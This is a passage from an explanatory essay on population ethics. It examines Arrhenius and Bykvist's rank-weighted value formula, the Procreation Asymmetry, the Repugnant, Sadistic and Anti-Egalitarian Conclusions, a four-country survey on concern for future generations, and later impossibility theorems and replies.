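Arrhenius and Bykvist conclude that it makes no moral difference who the future people are. They say society ought to choose A if the later people would gain more welfare from A than the present people would from B. In the example above, the later people's welfare is 500 higher under A, while the present people's is only 10 higher under B.

This is how a total utilitarian would reason, but Arrhenius and Bykvist's own formula doesn't always give the same result. Suppose β is 0.99 and the value of each life equals its welfare. There are 1,000 people now, with a welfare of 60 under A and 61 under B, and another 1,000 later, with 50 under A and 10 under B. If they all belong to one population, B scores higher, by about 6,100 to 6,000, because the present people take the first thousand places in the ranking and the later people hardly count. If the two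 generations are separate populations and χ is also 0.99, A scores higher, by about 10,950 to 7,090. The result therefore depends on where one population ends and the next begins, which they admit they cannot define exactly. This difficulty doesn't arise if the later people under A are happier than the present generation, since they then come first in the ranking.

### The Asymmetry

Perhaps the main argument for the person-affecting restriction is that it fits the common belief that it is wrong to create someone whose life will be miserable, but not wrong to remain childless when the child would have been happy. Arrhenius and Bykvist distinguish a strong and a weak form of this belief, known as the Asymmetry. In the strong form, adding a happy person makes a population neither better nor worse, while adding an unhappy person makes it worse. In the weak form, adding a happy person makes it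 better, but by less than giving the same welfare to people who will exist anyway. A loss to those people is as bad as adding people with an equal amount of negative welfare.

Arrhenius and Bykvist keep only the weak form. The strong form implies that a couple who become slightly less happy by having a happy child have made the outcome worse, and they find this hard to accept. They suspect the strong form seems plausible because people don't want a duty to have children. But someone who values the freedom of parents can reject such a duty and still think a happy child makes the world better.

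The Weak Asymmetry also fits a theory that ignores who people are. Suppose β is 0.9 and two people have lives worth 100 and 10. Under WUN, raising the second life by 10 adds 9 to the value of the population, while adding a third person at 10 adds 8.1. But WUN doesn't treat all losses as the Weak Asymmetry requires. Taking 10 from the second person lowers the population's value by 9, while adding someone at −10 lowers it by 10. The loss and the addition are equally bad if the person who loses already has a bad life.

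The strong form still has defenders. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that it is a mistake to treat well-being as something to promote. In his view, reasons to make people happy depend on those people existing, much as reasons to keep promises depend on having made them. Nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them, and he thinks the same holds for creating people just to make them happy.

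Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, reply that Frick assumes what he should explain. The reason not to create a miserable child must exist even if the child never does. Otherwise, people who decide against having the child would have had no such reason. So some reasons that concern a person do not depend on that person's existence, and Frick needs to explain why reasons to create happy people are different.

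Frick also proposes that people have a reason to ensure that, *if* they create someone, that person's life is worth living. If they cannot ensure this, they therefore have a reason not to create the person. But as Bykvist and Campbell point out, a principle that gives no reason to create happy people doesn't show that no such reason exists. In fact, parents who have a happy child make the conditional true, which the principle gives them a reason to do.

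To solve the non-identity problem, Frick adds that anyone who has a child has reason to want the child's life to go as well as possible in an absolute sense. The life of the happier of two possible children comes closer to this ideal. Bykvist and Campbell object that parents would then have reason for regret even if their child had a wonderful life, only because a better life was conceivable.

Arrhenius and Bykvist are open to a similar charge, since they derive their Weak Asymmetry partly from the belief that suffering weighs more than happiness, though they support that belief with separate cases, such as the mine. Other defenders of the Asymmetry let the rightness of an act depend on whether the agent performs it. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) argue in *The parent trap* that all such theories in the literature imply that the presence of wrong options can oblige people to have happy children,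 even when this is worse for them. The restriction also still has defenders. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, proposes a new version in which reasons for an act depend only on what would count for or against it from the points of view of particular individuals.

### How much people care about future generations

Fairbrother and colleagues, including Arrhenius and Bykvist, used the polling firm Ipsos MORI to survey 4,723 people in four countries in 2019. Respondents rated how much they cared about the quality of life of people not yet born, and how willing they were to lower their own standard of living for them. They then rated a policy that would impose costs now to benefit future people. The researchers randomly varied whether the policy would reduce global warming or the national debt, and whether the question mentioned higher taxes.

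| | Sweden | Spain | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,084 | 1,298 | 1,176 | 1,165 |
| Rated their concern at 5 or more out of 10 | 74% | 83% | 54% | 95% |
| Change in policy support when the question mentioned taxes | −0.91 | −1.10 | −0.67 | −0.25 |
| Difference in support with greater concern for future people | +0.98 | +0.84 | +0.66 | +0.43 |
| Difference in support with greater trust in institutions | +1.00 | +0.53 | +0.61 | +0.76 |

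The last three rows give points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the last two compare people one standard deviation apart in concern or trust. Across the four countries, trust in parliament, business, the media and universities predicted support about as well as concern did. Fairbrother and colleagues therefore attribute much of the opposition to distrust. The causation probably runs both ways, because people were less confident in government measures generally after reading a question about taxes.

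The percentages for concern are on the high side because they include everyone who chose the midpoint, and respondents may want to appear considerate. The questions also don't distinguish between people born in thirty years and people born in three thousand, so the answers cannot show whether respondents discount the remote future.

The argument about richer successors suggests that people who expect living standards to rise should be less willing to make sacrifices. Fairbrother and colleagues found the opposite in all four countries, and they think this is because optimists have more trust that sacrifices will bring benefits.

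The survey also bears on the Asymmetry. Some respondents read a reminder that increasing the world's population would give more people the chance to live. It raised support for an increase by 0.68 points in Sweden and by nearly 0.4 in Spain and China, but in South Korea the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. People who held the Strong Asymmetry would presumably find the reminder irrelevant, so the results from Sweden, Spain and China are slight evidence that some people see value in additional lives.

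## Comparing populations of different sizes

The overcrowded earth is the only one of the five energy cases that depends on how many people will exist. Suppose society can choose between a future with five billion people with a welfare of 100 each and one with 600 billion people with a welfare of 1 each. The totals are 500 billion and 600 billion, so total utilitarians have to prefer the larger population. Making the smaller population happier doesn't avoid this result, because some still larger population would again have the greater total. Total utilitarianism therefore implies the Repugnant Conclusion, which is that for any large population with good lives, some much larger one with lives barely worth living would be better.

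Parfit made the problem famous, but Arrhenius and Bykvist point out that Henry Sidgwick had described the trade-off by 1907. Sidgwick saw that consistent utilitarians should want a population to grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is greatest, even if the average falls.

Average utilitarianism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but ranks a single person with a welfare of 101 above five billion people at 100. Arrhenius and Bykvist call this a *Reversed Repugnant Conclusion* and look for a theory that avoids both conclusions.

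### Mixing average and total welfare

The simplest compromise multiplies average welfare by one weight and total welfare by another, then adds the results. Let a dull life be worth 1, a good life 2 and a perfect life 4. For five billion good lives to rank above 20 billion dull ones, the weight on the average has to be more than ten billion times the weight on the total. But with those weights, one perfect life ranks above the five billion good ones.

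The mixture also violates the Mere Addition Principle, which holds that adding people with positive welfare, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse. In Arrhenius and Bykvist's example, both weights are 1, and the original population is one person with a welfare of 100.

| Population | Average | Total | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| The same, plus one person at 2 | 51 | 102 | 153 |
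| The same, plus two people at 1 | 34 | 102 | 136 |
| The same, plus one person at −4 | 48 | 96 | 144 |

Adding a happy person lowers the value from 200 to 153. Adding one unhappy person also gives a better result than adding two happy ones. Arrhenius and Bykvist call this the Sadistic Conclusion and consider it "probably the most repulsive one" in their essay.

Later writers usually credit the Sadistic Conclusion to Arrhenius alone. *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, for example, traces it to Arrhenius's *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). In that paper he introduces it as "what I call the Sadistic Conclusion" and cites the 1995 text only on the weight of negative welfare. But the name and the definition were already in the joint text of August 1995. Arrhenius had presented an early version of his paper in Montreal that June, at the same congress where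 he and Bykvist presented parts of their chapter, so it is unclear which of them thought of it first.

The two faults in the table are connected. If adding happy people can lower a population's value, then adding someone only slightly unhappy will lower it by less. Arrhenius and Bykvist conclude that any theory that violates the Mere Addition Principle will also imply the Sadistic Conclusion, unless it gives suffering infinite weight or makes the badness of one person's suffering depend on how happy others are. The link also makes the Sadistic Conclusion less shocking than its name suggests. Every addition in the table lowers the value, so accepting the conclusion doesn't require saying that creating an unhappy person is good, only that it lowers the value by less than adding the two people at 1.

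Limiting the value of total welfare doesn't solve the problem as long as the average still counts, because above the limit only the average matters. Arrhenius and Bykvist illustrate this with ten billion people at welfare level 10. They write that adding one million people at −1 leaves an average of 4.5, while adding two million at +1 leaves an average of 4. Those averages would be correct if the original population were one million. With ten billion, the average stays above 9.99 in both cases, but adding the people at −1 still lowers it less than adding the people at +1, so the objection holds.

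In another group of theories, lives above a certain level of welfare take priority over any number of lives below it, so one person just above the level outweighs billions just below it.

### Ng's and Sider's theories

In 1989 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a count in which each additional person adds less than the one before, 1 + β + β² + …, with one term for each person. If β is 0.99, the count never exceeds 100. Each new person raises the count noticeably in a small population but barely changes it in a large one, where almost only the average matters. A huge population with low average welfare therefore cannot outrank a large one with high average welfare just by being bigger.

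Ng's theory therefore has the same problem as average utilitarianism when people are added. In Arrhenius's example, β is 0.9 and the population is one person with a welfare of 100. Adding two people at +1 lowers the value to about 92, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to about 94. Ng accepts that his theory violates the Mere Addition Principle but argues that, with β close to 1, it does so only in cases where the principle is less compelling. Arrhenius and Bykvist reply that such a β makes the theory more like total utilitarianism and brings it close to the Repugnant Conclusion.

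Arrhenius and Bykvist's stronger objection concerns unhappy populations. Suppose β is 0.99 and thousands of people live in misery at a welfare level of −10, which gives a value of about −1,000. If the population doubles and the added people are at −5, the average rises to −7.5 and the value to about −750. On Ng's theory, then, creating thousands of people with bad lives is an improvement.

In 1991 the philosopher Theodore Sider described a formula that weights each life by its place in a ranking. It ranks the happy lives from best to worst and the unhappy lives from worst to best, then multiplies the welfare of the lives in each list by 1, β, β² and so on, where β is between 0 and 1. A new happy life moves those below it in the first list down one place. Every existing place then holds a life at least as good as before, and the list gains a term at the end, so the value always rises. Sider's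 formula therefore satisfies the Mere Addition Principle. It also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because the first list's total has an upper limit.

The problem lies in the second list. If 1,000 people live at −100 and β is 0.99, adding another person at −100 lowers the value by only about 0.004. A person added at +1 would be the only happy person in this world, so their welfare counts in full. The formula therefore implies that creating both people makes the world better. Arrhenius credits this objection to Bykvist. Sider did not endorse the formula, because it favours unequal distributions of welfare.

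### PV and its cost

Arrhenius and Bykvist keep Sider's first list and stop dampening the second. Their formula for the value of a population, PV, is the last step of WUN applied to populations that may differ in size:

*PV = (p₁ + βp₂ + β²p₃ + …) + the sum of all negative lives*

Here p₁ is the value of the best life, p₂ that of the second best, and so on. PV avoids the Repugnant Conclusion because there is an upper limit to the total value that happy lives can contribute. It also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion because adding a happy life always raises a population's value and adding an unhappy life always lowers it.

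A drawback of PV is that it can favour inequality. Suppose β is 0.8. Two people with lives worth 14 and 5.5 have a value of 14 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 18.4, while two people at 10 each have a value of 10 + 8 = 18. PV ranks the first pair higher, although their total welfare is lower and less equally distributed. Arrhenius and Bykvist call this the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion. It follows for any β below 1, since the better-off person's gain only has to exceed β times the worse-off person's loss.

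They call this a major drawback, and it becomes much worse in large populations than the example with two people suggests. If 10,000 people each have a welfare of 50 and β is 0.99, raising one person to 51 and reducing 9,000 of the others to 1 lowers total welfare from 500,000 to about 59,000. Yet PV goes up, because the gain counts as 1 and the 9,000 losses together count as about 0.2.

### Why they accept inequality

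Arrhenius and Bykvist accept this result because they think every alternative is worse. Their argument, which Ng had made before them, compares three populations:

- The first is one billion people with high welfare, say 100.
- The second is the same billion plus a billion trillion others at 1, whose existence affects nobody else.
- The third has as many people as the second, but everyone is at 1.1.

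The Mere Addition Principle implies that the second population is not worse than the first, so it is at least as good if all populations are comparable. The third is perfectly equal and has more total welfare than the second, so anyone who prefers equal and happier populations of the same size must consider the third better. The third population is therefore better than the first, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

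One of three things must be given up: the Mere Addition Principle, the preference for equal and happier populations, or the avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius and Bykvist consider avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion the most important. They keep the Mere Addition Principle because rejecting it leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, so only the preference for equal and happier populations is left to give up. They grant that one could reasonably take the argument as proof that no theory based on welfare alone is acceptable, but they prefer to work out the best such theory available.

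Their ranking of the three is debatable. The Sadistic Conclusion is about choosing between two additions to the population that both make things worse, and it arises only when the choice affects the population's size. The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion also affects choices in which everyone exists either way. In the example with 10,000 people, a government could take nearly everything from 9,000 of its citizens to make one person slightly happier.

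### What counts as one population

A formula that ranks people needs a rule about whom to include. If it includes everyone who ever lives, then on theories such as Ng's, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how many ancient Egyptians there were and how happy they were. Arrhenius and Bykvist call this the Egyptology Conclusion. On Sider's formula, a happy child always makes the world better, but how much better still depends on the Egyptians. If β is 0.999 and 10,000 of them were happier than the child will be, the child's welfare counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its full weight.

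Counting only present and future people still includes people billions of years from now, and counting only those alive in one period still includes beings billions of light years away. Arrhenius and Bykvist call the second problem the Astronomy Conclusion. They draw a comparison with a curator who is choosing a painting for one museum and has no reason to consider the paintings in another.

This is why they count only contemporaries who interact, directly or through others, as one population. Most people on earth then belong to the same population, while an extreme hermit or a Martian does not.

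Adding up the values of separate populations would bring back the Repugnant Conclusion in another form, because the dampening would not limit the combined value of many lives barely worth living if they were spread thinly over time. The unified theory therefore dampens the value of good populations by χ, as well as that of happy moments by α and happy lives by β. When valuing a population, it counts only the part of each person's life spent in that population. Negative values count in full at all three levels.

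This makes the Egyptians' welfare relevant again. If their society was better than the present one, it ranks higher and lowers the weight of everything good that happens now. That can affect a choice between benefiting the present population and preventing suffering in a population that is bad on the whole.

Where the boundaries are drawn also matters because PV limits the total value of happy lives but not the total negative value of unhappy ones. Suppose β is 0.999, one life in a million is worth −10, and the rest are worth 10. The happy lives together can never be worth more than 10,000. A population of one billion has 1,000 unhappy lives, which cancel this out. Under PV, any larger population with the same proportion of unhappy lives is worse than no population at all.

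With two billion people, the value is about −10,000. But if the same two billion lives form 200 successive populations of ten million, each population is worth about 9,900. With χ at 0.99, the whole series is worth about 857,000. Parfit described a case much like this in *Reasons and Persons*, where the same lives are very bad if lived in one century and very good if spread over many. He called it the Absurd Conclusion. Arrhenius and Bykvist mention a version of it in a footnote, as an objection to one of the theories they reject, but do not apply it to PV.

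### The verdict on the overcrowded earth

Arrhenius and Bykvist conclude that when a population is already as large as today's, doubling everyone's welfare is better than doubling the number of people. They add that this does not mean that every small rise in welfare outweighs population growth, since the number of people still matters to some extent.

Whether that is true depends on β. Under PV, a population of unlimited size can be better than five billion people at welfare 100 only if its members' welfare exceeds 100 × (1 − β^5,000,000,000). If β is 0.999, this threshold is practically 100, so even a slight fall in welfare outweighs any amount of population growth. For population size to matter when there are already billions of people, β has to be extremely close to 1. At 0.9999999998 the threshold is about 63. At 0.99999999999 it is about 5, which is not far from the Repugnant Conclusion.

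A β this high also changes the verdict on the uranium mine. Suppose 200 victims fall from 0 to −150, a total loss of 30,000, and nine million consumers gain 0.1 each. With β at 0.9999999998, the gains are worth at least 330,000, even if everyone else on earth is happier than the consumers, so PV favours opening the mine. β determines both how strongly a few victims are protected against many small gains and how much population growth is worth, and in these examples no single value gives good results for both.

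### The impossibility theorems

Arrhenius continued the negative side of the project in his Uppsala thesis, *Future Generations: A Challenge for Moral Theory* (2000), which opens with a paradox about an overcrowded future and proves six impossibility theorems, four about the value of populations and two about right and wrong choices. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius (1999) observes that many earlier results depended on the Mere Addition Principle, so a critic could escape them by rejecting it.

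The theorem in Arrhenius's 2000 article does without that principle. It shows that a theory must imply the Repugnant, Sadistic or Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion if it ranks all populations by welfare and meets three conditions:

- **Dominance:** if two populations are equally large and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the first is better.
- **Addition:** if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
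- **Minimal Non-Extreme Priority:** for some number *n*, adding *n* very happy people and one slightly unhappy person is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people whose lives are barely worth living.

The proof assumes that a theory meets the three conditions and avoids all three conclusions, then derives a contradiction. It starts with a core of very happy people and takes lives at welfare levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 to be barely worth living. If *m* is large enough, each population in the table is at least as good as the one above it.

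| | Population | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The core and *m* + *n* people at 3 | |
| 2 | The core and *n* + 1 people at 4 | Addition, with no Repugnant or Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion |
| 3 | The core, *n* very happy people and one slightly unhappy person | Minimal Non-Extreme Priority |
| 4 | The core, *n* very happy people and *m* people at 1 | No Sadistic Conclusion |
| 5 | As many people as in population 4, all at 2 | No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion |

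Population 2 cannot be worse than population 1. A population the same size as population 1, with everyone at 4, would have a higher average and so be at least as good. The core can be chosen so that it is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living, including that one, so the core alone is at least as good as population 1. If population 2 were worse than population 1, it would also be worse than the core, and adding the people at 4 would be bad. By the Addition condition, adding the larger group at 3 would then be at least as bad, which contradicts the assumption that population 2 is worse.

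Population 5 therefore has to be at least as good as population 1. But the two are equally large, and everyone in population 1 is better off, so by Dominance population 1 is better.

PV implies the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion, so the theorem does not refute it. But PV also fails Minimal Non-Extreme Priority. If β is 0.999 and a million people already live at 100, any number of further people at 100 add practically nothing, while one person at −1 takes away a full point. Five years after the report, Arrhenius wrote that theories that fail this condition give too much weight to negative welfare, a criticism that applies to his and Bykvist's own theory.

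PV avoids both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* reports a theorem by Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson that, under a mild condition, no theory can avoid both if it ranks populations of the same size as utilitarians do. The theorem does not apply to PV, which does not rank such populations by total welfare. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) argues that a theory can avoid both without dropping standard axioms of population economics.

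### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Another response is to accept the conclusion that Arrhenius and Bykvist most wanted to avoid. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that most people, even in rich countries, may have lives only just worth living, so the crowded world may be much like the present one. In his thesis, Arrhenius answers that this would show only that the present world is worse than people think. The comparison between very happy lives and barely good ones is hard to accept whichever kind people now have. He adds that Tännsjö's hedonism ranks some vast population of people who each live for one slightly happy minute above any population with the welfare of today's rich countries.

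In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors, including Ng, Tännsjö, Campbell and Stefánsson, published a statement called *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agree that implying the Repugnant Conclusion does not by itself make a theory inadequate, and that avoiding it should no longer be the central goal of population ethics.

If they are right, the 1995 argument for PV loses its starting point. One could keep both the Mere Addition Principle and the preference for equal and happier populations, as total utilitarians do. Arrhenius and Bykvist would still have their objection to the mine, because it doesn't depend on population size. Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion also doesn't remove every conflict. In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (2011), Arrhenius proves a theorem that replaces the demand to avoid that conclusion with a weaker condition,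 which he argues is more convincing.

In *Escaping the Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, a chapter in Mosquera and Torpman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2024), Bykvist suggests that when no theory meets every condition, we can choose between theories by how close each comes to doing so. He takes three populations like those in the 1995 argument and three demands: the second should be better than the first, the third better than the second, and the first better than the third. A theory gets no penalty points for meeting a demand, 1 for calling the two populations equally good, and 2 for reversing the order.

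Three populations can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed. The best three rankings score 2, the seven with ties score 3, and the remaining three score 4. Each of the best three violates exactly one demand: one violates mere addition, one violates equality, and one implies the Repugnant Conclusion. PV's ranking and total utilitarianism's are both among these three, so they score equally well.

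To break the tie, Bykvist proposes also considering how serious each violation is, how far-fetched the cases are in which it occurs, and how confident one is in each demand. He does not know how to weigh these against one another. The test of far-fetchedness seems to count against the choice he and Arrhenius made in 1995, because the Repugnant Conclusion usually involves enormous populations, while the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion can arise with just two people.
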